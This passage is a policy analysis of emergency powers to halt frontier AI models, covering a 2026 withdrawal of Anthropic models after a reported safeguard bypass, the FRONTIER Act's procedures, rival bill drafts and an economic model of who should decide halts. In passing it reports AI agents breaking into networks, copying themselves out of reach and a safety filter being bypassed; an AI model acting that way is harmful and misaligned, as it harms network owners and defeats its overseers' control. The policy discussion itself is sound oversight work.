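Several outside experts took Anthropic's side. Cybersecurity specialists told the administration in an open letter that other leading models had the same problem. Katie Moussouris, who reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, called the government's response wildly disproportionate. On the public evidence, Anthropic seems to have been right about the report itself. Officials may still have been right to worry on June 11, when they had a warning from a major technology company and little time to check it.

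Officials also had reasons to distrust Anthropic. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations that could use an earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of links to China. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models. A developer with a better relationship with the government might have had a few days to answer the same report.

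Anthropic's engineers reached Washington by June 14, but the talks were at an impasse two days later. The NSA and CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, rejected the company's first changes as inadequate. On June 26, Lutnick allowed some trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. The department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 went back on sale on July 1.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was not immediately clear which changes had persuaded officials. According to Anthropic,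 the government's own researchers at CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards on the product the government had forced off the market, and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

Part of the trouble was that there was no agreed scale for the severity of a bypass. Anthropic has since proposed one with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others. It rates a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The two sides in the June dispute disagreed about the first of these, so the scale would not have ended the dispute. But it might have helped them identify where they disagreed, and testing several models side by side could then have done much to settle the question.

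### Early access and the people who use it

Ten days before the withdrawal, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI. According to Lawfare, it called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement.

The arrangement soon became less voluntary in practice. After the June withdrawal, an administration official told Axios that any future model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government before release. OpenAI showed the government its GPT-5.6 models in advance and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners. LawAI called the June decision a de facto licensing regime and argued that Congress urgently needed to pass a proper framework. It is hard to tell how well early access has worked since.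 The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

Early access could still make emergency decisions much better. In 30 days, officials can record what a model does on standard hacking tasks and how other models compare. When a warning arrives, they can check it against those results within hours. Fable was a poor test because Anthropic released it only a week after Trump signed the order. But government testers had already worked on Fable's safeguards, and that did not prevent the surprise.

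The order is also less useful for internal models, such as the prototype in the Hugging Face breach, because a model its developer never releases has no release date to count back from. The breach also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and the June preview of that generation did not prevent the breach.

CAISI is the natural place for this work, but its future is insecure. According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, a draft bill in June would have established CAISI in law and given it $100 million a year. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft, does not mention CAISI. It gives most of the technical work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce, whom the Secretary would appoint, and funds the office only through fees that cover the cost of registering developers. CAISI had also lost two of its leading figures, Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, by late July.

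The June negotiations show that the necessary skills are spread thinly across many agencies. CAISI and the NSA judged the fixes, while the Treasury, the national cyber director and the White House science office joined the technical discussions. One person told Axios that the government had brought in far more agencies than one would expect for a single technical issue. In a real emergency, gathering so many people could take longer than the emergency lasts.

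### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce order a halt before anyone has finished checking the evidence, then require better evidence to continue it. The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives sets out the procedure in four steps.

The Secretary consults the Under Secretary and makes a preliminary determination that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary may overrule the Under Secretary. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing that there is no time.

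A **provisional order** takes effect as soon as the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. It needs no technical assessment, but it must describe the danger "with reasonable particularity", state what would end the order, and set out any corrective action that would remove the danger.

The developer has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must then decide within 30 days. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order and give the developer all the information behind it.

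A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it on a new finding.

If Lutnick had used this procedure against Anthropic on June 12, the latest possible dates would have been:

| Step | Latest date |
|---|---|
| Congress receives a copy of the order | June 15 |
| Anthropic asks for a hearing | June 22 |
| Secretary decides after the hearing | July 22 |
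| Provisional order lapses or a final order replaces it | July 27 |
| First final order lapses | October 25 |

The formal process could have taken longer than the improvised one. The real controls ended on June 30, but under the bill the Secretary could have waited until July 12 to decide, even if Anthropic had asked for a hearing on the first day. The main advantage of the formal process would have been fairness, because Anthropic would have known what it was accused of and what it had to do. The order could also have been narrower, since the bill lets the Secretary restrict particular users, purposes or means of access. Lutnick could have restricted Fable's work on software security and left the rest on sale. Anthropic's eventual fix worked similarly, by sending blocked requests to an older model.

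#### How strong the safeguards are

Some of the bill's protections are weaker than they look. The Secretary runs the hearing, or appoints the officer who does, and decides whether the Secretary's own evidence was "adequate", a term the bill does not define. A final order needs a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for making one. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish methods, so a Secretary could avoid the assessment by not doing so.

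No court can review a provisional order until a final order replaces it, except on constitutional claims. After that, a judge may set the final order aside only if it is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Judges usually defer to agencies under this test, particularly on technical questions.

The requirement that a risk be "imminent" is also weaker than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as one that is "present or impending", and a catastrophic risk, as in the state laws, only has to be foreseeable and material. Under a literal reading, the risk has to exist now, but the harm could be years away. An official might believe that many powerful models pose such a risk. A court could well rule that "imminent" has a stricter meaning, but only after the provisional order had expired.

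The bill also leaves unclear how it would treat Anthropic's main defence, that other models could do the same thing. For weapons, including cyber weapons, the bill counts only help that "is not publicly available", which seems to favour Anthropic. But its separate exclusion for publicly accessible information applies only if the information is available from a source other than an AI model. Congress should settle this, because developers will probably make the same argument in every such dispute.

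#### How sure the Secretary should be

An order on thin evidence is easier to justify if it is short. Suppose that a halt costs the developer and its customers $10 million a day, and would prevent $1 billion in damage if the danger is real. If *p* is the chance that it is real, a halt of *d* days is worthwhile when

*p* × $1 billion > *d* × $10 million.

| Length of halt | Chance of real danger needed |
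|---|---|
| 3 days | 3% |
| 18 days, as in June | 18% |
| 45 days | 45% |
| 90 days | 90% |

The figures are invented, and a danger to many lives would justify a halt even if it were much less likely, but the example shows why officials should use the first few days to test the claim. A halt ordered on a 10 percent suspicion is a reasonable precaution if the Secretary drops it after three days of reassuring tests, but it does far more harm than the suspicion justified if it lasts 45 days because nobody is available to run them.

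The bill requires the Secretary to lift an order once the danger has gone, but allows the Secretary 14 days to answer a developer's request. Requiring the Secretary to begin technical tests within a day and reconsider the order every few days would fit this reasoning better than a single 45-day limit. This would require staff who can run the tests, and the bill does not fund such staff.

### Secret evidence

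The June letter gave Anthropic no details of the national security concern, and Anthropic had to guess which report was behind it. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used Amazon's technique. It was unclear what evidence they had. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos in their conversations.

If the suspicion was genuine, keeping it secret may have made it harder to check. Anthropic required customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse. The model had been on sale for only three days, so Anthropic should have had nearly all of the relevant records. If officials had shared even a rough description of the group and its methods, Anthropic's staff could have searched those records that evening. They might have found an attack in progress, or found nothing and given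 officials a reason to doubt their source.

The FRONTIER Act would help, because at a hearing the Secretary must hand over everything the order relied on. The provision makes no exception for classified information, although the copy sent to Congress may have a classified annex. Intelligence agencies might refuse to let the Secretary use their evidence because they want to protect their sources. The Secretary would then have to drop the case or rest the order on weaker evidence that the developer could see. It might be more workable to give the developer an unclassified summary and let a few employees or lawyers with security clearances read the rest.

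A developer may wait weeks for a hearing, but it needs some of this information in the first hours, while it is trying to fix the problem. The provisional order's description of the danger could provide it, if officials write it for engineers as well as lawyers.

The bill would also make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order that evaded the procedure would be unenforceable, and the developer could sue. But officials could still issue another letter like the June one by giving a different reason, such as the chance that a model might reach a foreign intelligence service.

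### Anthropic's draft and California's proposal

In its June statement, Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process. In October, Politico obtained a draft bill that the company had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that a judge in Washington, D.C., would halt the model.

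California Governor Gavin Newsom proposed a shutdown power in a September 2026 order, reviving the "kill switch" idea from a bill he had vetoed in 2024 (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*).

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | Anthropic's October draft | California's November recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the halt | Secretary of Commerce | A judge in Washington, D.C. | The state |
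| Danger required | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same figures, from three named causes | "An emergency" |
| Main source of evidence | Anything the Secretary has, including referrals from verification organizations | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom developers may pay | Expanded incident reports and independent testing |

Safety advocates attacked Anthropic's draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are today. The June order supports the second point, because it required neither a judge nor a threat of mass casualties. The draft also looks narrower than the framework Anthropic published in June, which the Institute for Security and Technology describes as letting the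 government block or reverse releases that fail safety tests. A failed test is much easier to prove than an imminent catastrophe. An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft represented the framework's proposals, but the company later promised to revise it, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

The FRONTIER Act uses the same casualty and damage figures, so the threshold does not explain the whole difference. More important, the Act would let the Secretary halt a model first and defend the decision later, while Anthropic's draft appears to require a judge's approval before the halt. Judges can act within hours, but officials would have to persuade one with whatever evidence they had by then, much of which might have come from the developer. A compromise would let the Secretary alone halt a model for two or three days and require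 a judge's approval to extend the halt.

Other critics worry more about overuse. Dean Ball, an AI policy expert who briefly served in the Trump administration, said he could not tell whether the June order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that it could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. If he is right, one badly judged halt could delay the warnings officials need to judge the next. The effect may be weaker because officials heard about the June problem from another company, so Anthropic was not punished for its own candour. But other developers could still decide to tell Washington as little as possible.

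Newsom's recommendations do not define an emergency or specify how long a shutdown could last, so the legislature would have to decide both. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The state would need technical help to use the shutdown power well, and it has begun to arrange some. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes two recently signed laws that create a framework for independent verification organizations and a registry of AI auditors.

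The FRONTIER Act could leave California with the power to order a shutdown but without the evidence it needs to decide when to use it. The act would stop states from imposing new duties on developers for disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. A shutdown power might survive because it does not clearly fall into any of these areas, but testing and reporting requirements probably would not.

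### The cryptography warnings

Better evidence does not always produce agreement. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects payments, messages and state secrets. They told the US government and restricted access to the findings. In early December, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies announced no pause but said they were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

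The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. US officials also saw no "immediate and widespread threat", according to The Record, although they urged organizations to replace vulnerable systems sooner. The dispute was apparently about whether it was safe to keep looking for more weaknesses. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. An intelligence agency might answer that each new discovery is another secret that someone could steal before the repairs are finished.

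A prepared government can judge a technical claim quickly, as it did with a separate set of results that Anthropic published on November 30. The results included a new attack on a family of codes meant to withstand quantum computers. Three days later, the National Institute of Standards and Technology announced that it had assessed the work and remained confident in its standards. The institute had written those standards, Anthropic had published computer-checkable proofs, and a panel of outside cryptographers had already examined the main result. Officials had none of these advantages when Jassy called Bessent in June.

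The NSA presumably has plenty of experts who can understand a weakness in a code. Its reported request was about what should happen next, and earlier or more detailed notice would not have settled that.

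## When should the better-informed side make the decision?

If officials can't judge a danger in time, they could leave the decision to the developer, which already has the evidence but also has reasons to keep its system running. Economists have studied this trade-off since the 1980s, mostly using examples from companies, such as a head office that relies on a division manager who wants a bigger budget. Their work supports letting a developer halt a system without asking anyone, but not giving it the final say on whether to keep the system running.

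### Taking advice or handing over the decision

The standard model comes from *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982). One side knows the true state of the world and sends a message to the other, which then decides. Economists call the message cheap talk because sending it doesn't directly affect either side's payoff and the recipient can't check it.

Applied to a halt, the model has three quantities:

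- *t* is the level of use that would be best for the public, from 0 (a complete halt) to 1 (no restriction). Only the developer knows *t*, and officials think every value equally likely.
- *a* is the level of use that somebody actually chooses.
- *b* is the developer's bias. The developer wants the level to be *t* + *b*, which is higher than the public would want.

The public's loss is (*a* − *t*)², so a mistake twice as large causes four times the loss. The developer's loss is (*a* − *t* − *b*)². The units are arbitrary, so only comparisons between losses matter.

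Koessler (2008), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a set of lecture slides with the same title as the paper, derives the public's average loss under three arrangements. Officials who decide blind do best to choose the midpoint, 1/2, and lose 1/12, or 0.083, on average. If they hand over the decision, the developer always chooses *t* + *b*, and the loss is *b*². If they ask for advice and then decide, the loss is

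1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3,

where *N* is the largest number of different messages that officials can believe.

*N* is small because the developer has a reason to exaggerate. If officials believed exact figures, the developer would add *b* to each one. Officials would then discount the figures, and the developer would exaggerate more, so it can credibly report only rough categories. When *b* is 0.1, the developer can credibly report only whether *t* is below or above 0.3, and officials respond with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 or 0.65. A developer that knows *t* is exactly 0.3 wants 0.4, which is halfway between those responses, so it gains nothing by lying. In general, *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

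At a bias of 0.1, the public's loss is 0.031 if the developer only advises and 0.010 if it makes the decision. Handing over the decision works better here because the developer's choice is always slightly wrong, while officials who know only a rough category are often badly wrong. Above a bias of about 0.29, the loss from handing over the decision completely (*b*²) exceeds the loss when officials decide without the developer's information (1/12), so officials do better to decide themselves.

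They can do better still by letting the developer choose any level of use up to a limit. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) summarises this result, which goes back to the economist Bengt Holmström. In the standard case the best limit is 1 − *b*, and the loss falls to *b*² − 4*b*³/3 for biases up to 1/2. The table compares the arrangements. The loss from deciding without the developer's information is 0.083 in every row.

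| Bias *b* | Believable messages *N* | Advice | Decision handed over | Handed over with a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

With a bias of 0.3, delegating the decision completely to the developer is worse than having the government decide without the developer's information, but delegating it with a limit is much better. The developer may always restrict its system further than the limit requires, but may not run it above the limit, however safe it believes the system to be.

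The losses depend on the assumption that every value of *t* is equally likely, which is unrealistic for AI because no restriction is necessary on most days. The general conclusions depend less on this assumption. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that delegation beats advice for many other distributions, except, according to Koessler's summary, when the expert knows only a little more and communication is very noisy. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, found that a limit is the best arrangement for almost all common distributions when the bias is small, and that complete delegation is never best.

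### Authority on paper and in practice

A government that keeps the legal right to decide may not control the decision. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what happens. A boss who knows little will usually approve whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes, for fear of choosing something worse. This is more likely when the decision is urgent, because the boss has less time to investigate.

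Their model shows how little the legal right may matter. Let *E* be the chance that officials find out for themselves which response to an alarm is best, and *e* the chance that the developer does. Let *α* be the share of the best possible result that the public gets when the developer chooses its own favourite response. Leaving aside the cost of investigating, the public gets

- *E* + (1 − *E*)*eα* if officials keep the right to decide
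- *eα* + (1 − *e*)*E* if the developer has it.

Suppose that *E* is 10 percent, *e* is 80 percent and *α* is 0.7. The public gets 0.604 of the best result if officials hold the legal right to decide and 0.58 if the developer holds it. The difference is small because the legal right matters only when both sides know the answer, which happens 8 percent of the time. If holding the right made the developer investigate harder and raised *e* to 90 percent, the public would get 0.64, which is more than the 0.604 it gets when officials decide.

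Aghion and Tirole see this extra effort as a main benefit of delegation, but it is doubtful that delegating halt decisions would produce it. Their subordinate investigates in the hope of finding a project it likes, but a developer that searches its logs may find a reason to stop selling its product. Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, studied an agent that must make an effort to learn the facts. The best rule caps high decisions, as before, and also forbids decisions close to the one the agent would have made without investigating. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for dismissing a severe alarm has a similar effect, because staff can't carry on without looking into it.

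Aghion and Tirole also describe a compromise in which a subordinate acts without prior approval and the boss may step in later. Stepping in has drawbacks, so the boss does it only when the stakes are high. Most American frontier developers already work under a similar arrangement, since they need no permit to run a model but may face an order to stop. Officials can issue such an order when they have a source other than the developer. In the June 2026 withdrawal, they had heard about the bypass from Amazon and didn't depend on Anthropic's account.

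### When a halt is worth its cost

An emergency usually begins with a simpler choice, whether to stop a system while the government gathers evidence or leave it running. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. If it is real, leaving the system running until the government acts costs *D*. If it is not, halting in the meantime costs *K*. A halt of a real danger adds no cost in this model, because the government would have ordered one anyway. Halting is worthwhile when

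*pD* > (1 − *p*)*K*, which means *p* > *K*/(*K* + *D*).

If *K* is $144 million and *D* is $10 billion, the public would want a halt at any probability above 1.4 percent. Both figures are illustrative, but *K* is a plausible cost for stopping a leading developer's sales for a day. DW reported in June that Anthropic's revenue was nearly $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day.

The developer reaches a different answer because it bears most of the cost of a needless halt but only part of the damage from a real danger. Victims, their insurers and the government bear the rest of that damage. The table shows when a developer that cares only about its own losses would halt, if it bears all of *K*.

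| Developer's share of *D* | Probability at which it halts |
|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4% |
| 50% | 2.8% |
| 25% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 22% |
| 1% | 59% |

At a 10 percent chance of danger, for example, waiting costs the public $1 billion on average and halting costs $130 million. A developer that bears 5 percent of *D* expects to lose only $50 million by waiting, so it keeps the system running.

The 1.4 percent figure comes from assuming a disaster. Most of the incidents of 2026 did far less damage, and many halts would cost far less than a day of sales:

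| What stops | *K* | *D* | Public wants a halt above | Developer bearing 5% of *D* halts above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One internal test | $1 million | $100 million | 1% | 17% |
| One internal test | $1 million | $10 billion | 0.01% | 0.2% |
| All customer use | $144 million | $100 million | 59% | 97% |
| All customer use | $144 million | $10 billion | 1.4% | 22% |

A slight suspicion of a $100 million break-in is enough reason to stop a single test, but not to withdraw a popular model. The ExploitGym run that OpenAI's staff let continue on June 27 was such a test. Being able to halt one activity at a time is valuable partly because it makes *K* small enough for early action.

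### Free to halt, but not to keep running

In every row, the developer waits for stronger evidence than the public would want, so its decision to halt is much more informative than its decision to continue. In the $10 billion case, a developer that halts all customer use must think the danger at least 22 percent likely. Officials who trusted its judgement of the evidence would want a halt at 1.4 percent, so they have no reason to make it wait for permission. A developer that continues reveals only that its estimate is below 22 percent. That estimate might be 0.1 percent, and the public would agree with continuing, but it might also be 15 percent, and the public would want a halt.

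Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen (2014), in *Accept or Reject?*, reach the same conclusion in a formal model of yes-or-no decisions. An agent knows more about a project than its principal does and is biased towards accepting it. If the principal would otherwise accept the project, it has no reason to ignore the agent's advice to reject. If the principal would otherwise reject the project, the agent's advice to accept is worth following only when the agent's bias is small. Keeping an AI system running corresponds to accepting the project, and the principal's cutoff is the same as the halt threshold above.

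The developer in the example has a large bias. Because it bears only a twentieth of *D*, it makes the same choices as a developer that bears all of *D* but gains 20 times as much as the public from keeping a safe system running. Once officials have their own grounds for thinking a danger exceeds the public's threshold, they should give little weight to such a developer's unsupported assurance that the system is safe.

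Garfagnini and colleagues also found that delegation loses its advantage over advice when there are only two options. An agent choosing between yes and no can't slant its advice slightly, so a principal that believes the advice decides as the agent would have. So when a developer wants to halt, the main benefit of letting it decide is speed. In the invented case of the password-copying agent, a developer that halted on detection saved the 12 days that notice and decision would have taken.

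A government that keeps the power to order a halt has something like a veto over the system's continued use. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually harms the principal unless the conflict of interest is extreme. But Marino (2007), in *Delegation versus Veto in Organizational Games of Strategic Communication*, replied that a veto is better at any feasible level of conflict if it leads the agent to shut down bad projects it would otherwise have pursued. Both results support keeping the power to order a halt. A developer that won't halt until the chance of a $10 billion disaster reaches 22 percent has a severe conflict of interest, and a developer that expects a halt order may halt first to avoid it.

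Permission to halt makes no difference in the cases between 1.4 and 22 percent, because the developer doesn't want to halt. To bring about a halt in those cases, a law has to make the developer bear more of the damage, require a halt in defined circumstances, or give someone else the power to order one.

### Testing the assumptions

**Officials can sometimes check what they hear.** Advice does so badly in the table of losses mainly because they can't check it there. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable disclosure, as in Grossman's example of the apple seller. Logs that a developer can't alter undetected make its reports verifiable. If officials learned everything the developer knew, their loss would be zero, and keeping the decision would be better than delegating it. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), which uses the Crawford and Sobel model to test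 the honesty of language models, confirms that the loss would be zero.

But reading the logs takes time, and OpenAI took nine days to connect its own agents with the Hugging Face break-in. Verifiable logs therefore strengthen the case for government control more in the following days and weeks than in the first few hours. They also matter more than having a neutral mediator. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) shows that if a mediator hears only the informed side's report, officials' loss is at least *b*(1 − *b*)/3, where *b* is that side's bias. At a bias of 0.1, the minimum is 0.030, barely below the 0.031 from direct advice. So an embedded assessor would add almost nothing by relaying the company's account, but might add a great deal by reading the logs.

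**The developer pays for a needless halt.** Customers pay too, and a hospital or power company might lose far more than it spends on the model. If the developer bears 5 percent of *D* and loses $144 million from a halt, its threshold for halting matches the public's when everybody else loses about $2.7 billion. Above that, the developer will halt too readily. It could also use a claimed danger as a pretext to cut off a customer it was in a dispute with. A law could address both problems without requiring prior approval, by making the developer justify the halt afterwards and keep a safe fallback for critical customers. In June, Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available after it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fortune.

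**A halt works.** If a halt would prevent only a share *h* of the damage, the public's threshold becomes *K*/(*K* + *hD*). In the $10 billion case, it rises from 1.4 percent to 2.8 percent if *h* is one half, and to about 13 percent if *h* is one tenth. A halt can fail because an agent has already copied itself elsewhere, because the developer misses some copies (as OpenAI did in July), or because the model's weights are public. When a halt would probably fail, warning the potential victims may do more good than trying to stop the system.

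A developer that halts may lose customers to a competitor. The developer counts all of those sales as a loss, but the public loses less because much of their value moves to the rival. If $100 million of the $144 million moved to rivals, the public's threshold for halting would fall to 0.4 percent while the developer's stayed at 22 percent. A fall in the developer's valuation can widen this gap much further. Fortune reported in June that a funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion. If a halt cut that value by 1 percent, the owners would lose another $9.65 billion, and a developer that counted their loss would wait until the danger was 95 percent likely before halting.

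Competition can also weaken the public's case for a halt. If customers switch to a rival's model with the same weakness, the halt prevents little damage, and *h* is close to zero. An order covering every model with the weakness would prevent more, but only the government could issue one. Officials should also be wary of warnings from a rival, because the rival may gain from a halt even if there is no danger.

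**The developer understands what it sees.** The thresholds assume that the developer's estimate of *p* is reasonable. OpenAI's staff did not recognise the danger in June, so their estimate was probably very low. With that estimate, even a developer that bore the whole loss from a disaster would have kept the system running. Garfagnini and colleagues found that a principal with its own evidence does better to hear the agent's advice and keep the decision than to delegate it. A government with intelligence reports or warnings from other companies is in that position.

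**The government acts for the public.** Officials may expect more blame for a disaster than for a needless halt. If they counted all of *D* but only a tenth of *K*, they would order a halt when the probability of disaster was 0.14 percent, a tenth of the public's threshold. They might also use a halt to punish a company they disliked. Ben Murphy warns that halts used as punishment make companies less open, and Aghion and Tirole's model supports him, because in it a subordinate who expects a boss to misuse information shares less of it. The developer's bias still justifies letting officials overrule its decision to keep running, but officials should have to produce evidence soon afterwards because they may be biased too.

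## Should developers be allowed or required to halt first and report afterwards?

American developers don't need permission to halt their own systems, and both OpenAI and Anthropic halted some of their work in 2026 without an order. But a developer may prefer to keep going, so lawmakers have to decide whether to require a halt for some dangers. They also have to decide what happens to customers who depend on the system.

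### Four possible rules

| Rule | What the developer does when it finds a danger | Who decides first |
|---|---|---|
| Notify and wait | Tells the government and keeps the system running until officials reply | Officials |
| Free to halt | Stops the system if it chooses, then reports | The developer |
| Bound to halt | Must stop the system once a set trigger is met, then reports | Whoever wrote the trigger |
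| Partial halt | May stop anything except what essential services depend on, and needs permission for the rest | The developer for most uses, officials for essential ones |

A notify-and-wait rule has little support for emergencies, and none of the three House bills would impose one. Section 214 of the Communications Act imposes such a rule on telephone companies, which generally cannot end service to a community without federal permission, since people may have no other way to call for help. Lawmakers might want something similar if hospitals came to depend on one AI model. But the rule works only if officials are willing to act. President Trump said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), although his administration had forced the withdrawal of Anthropic's models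 in June.

Arnold and Llerena favour something close to allowing developers to halt first and report afterwards. They would let a company concentrate on containing an incident and, if fast reporting would interfere, send only a simple notice until the incident is over.

Most supporters of binding rules for developers want companies to set their limits in advance. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, recommend that Chinese regulators require frontier developers to keep written policies that set out what they will do when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Pausing a model's release is one of the measures in existing policies.

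The AI Kill Switch Act has some features of a partial halt. Its supporters include Americans for Responsible Innovation, ControlAI and the Alliance for Secure AI. In statements published by Congressman Ted Lieu's office, they ask for a working off switch and government power to use it. Neither measure would require a developer to use the switch without being asked.

### What the law requires now

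The Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to stop their systems and to do so when ordered, but the U.S. House of Representatives text does not expressly require them to halt without an order. Because the Secretary of Homeland Security can issue an order only after an incident, the bill relies on developers to act when there is only a credible risk.

One provision comes close to imposing a duty. It requires the Secretary, when writing the rules, to consider a graduated framework that "applies when there is evidence of a credible risk". The sentence concerns what developers must be *able* to do, though a Secretary might read it as authority to make them slow or suspend a system without being asked. The bill also covers only companies that make "such technology" available to others, so it may not reach a prototype that never leaves the developer, such as the research model in the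 Hugging Face breach.

| Law or bill | Duty to halt without an order |
|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | None expressly |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Emergency procedure starts with the Secretary of Commerce; framework standards might add a duty |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | None, but a large developer can face a fine for breaking a promise to pause in its own framework |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes, for signatories that judge a model's systemic risks unacceptable |
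| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, for some users and providers |
| China's generative AI measures | Yes, for illegal content and illegal use |

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Code agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise they must first reduce the risks, if necessary by restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. They therefore have a duty to halt without being asked, but each company applies criteria that it wrote itself.

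The AI Act is stricter about high-risk systems, such as hiring software. Under Article 20, a provider with reason to think that its system breaks the Act must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. Under Article 26, an organization using such a system must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities if it finds that the system may endanger people's health, safety or rights. Neither article covers frontier models as such. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems.

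Article 14 of China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers to report illegal content and also to promptly stop generating and transmitting it. If a customer is using the service for something illegal, the provider must respond with measures such as a warning, limits on functions or suspension, and keep the records.

Article 14 would fit an emergency like the Medicare breach badly, because a break-in is not content and the customer may have asked for nothing illegal. Article 13 also gives providers a reason not to halt, since it requires them to keep their services safe, stable and sustained. A company unsure whether Article 14 covered its problem might hesitate to cut customers off.

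Chinese guidance on agents goes further than the law. In early 2026, an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments. Zhang and colleagues describe how regulators restricted it at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The state-backed AI Industry Alliance told organizations to monitor such agents in real time and shut down any risk as soon as they found it.

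### What developers have promised

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. According to Zhang and colleagues, eight of them did not publish the safety frameworks that were supposed to contain those thresholds.

Anthropic once promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Its stated reason, in the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, is that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

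The policy still promises to delay development and deployment as needed in two situations, both involving models that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good.

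Both conditions depend on what competitors are doing, which a company may not know in an emergency. In all other cases, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing, and Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Its policy therefore always allows a halt but requires one only in two unusual situations.

The argument about competitors is reasonable for a pause of many months in building stronger models. It is much weaker for stopping an agent that is breaking into somebody's network, since a developer would lose almost none of its lead by halting for a few hours. A company could commit to emergency halts without promising to stop development unilaterally.

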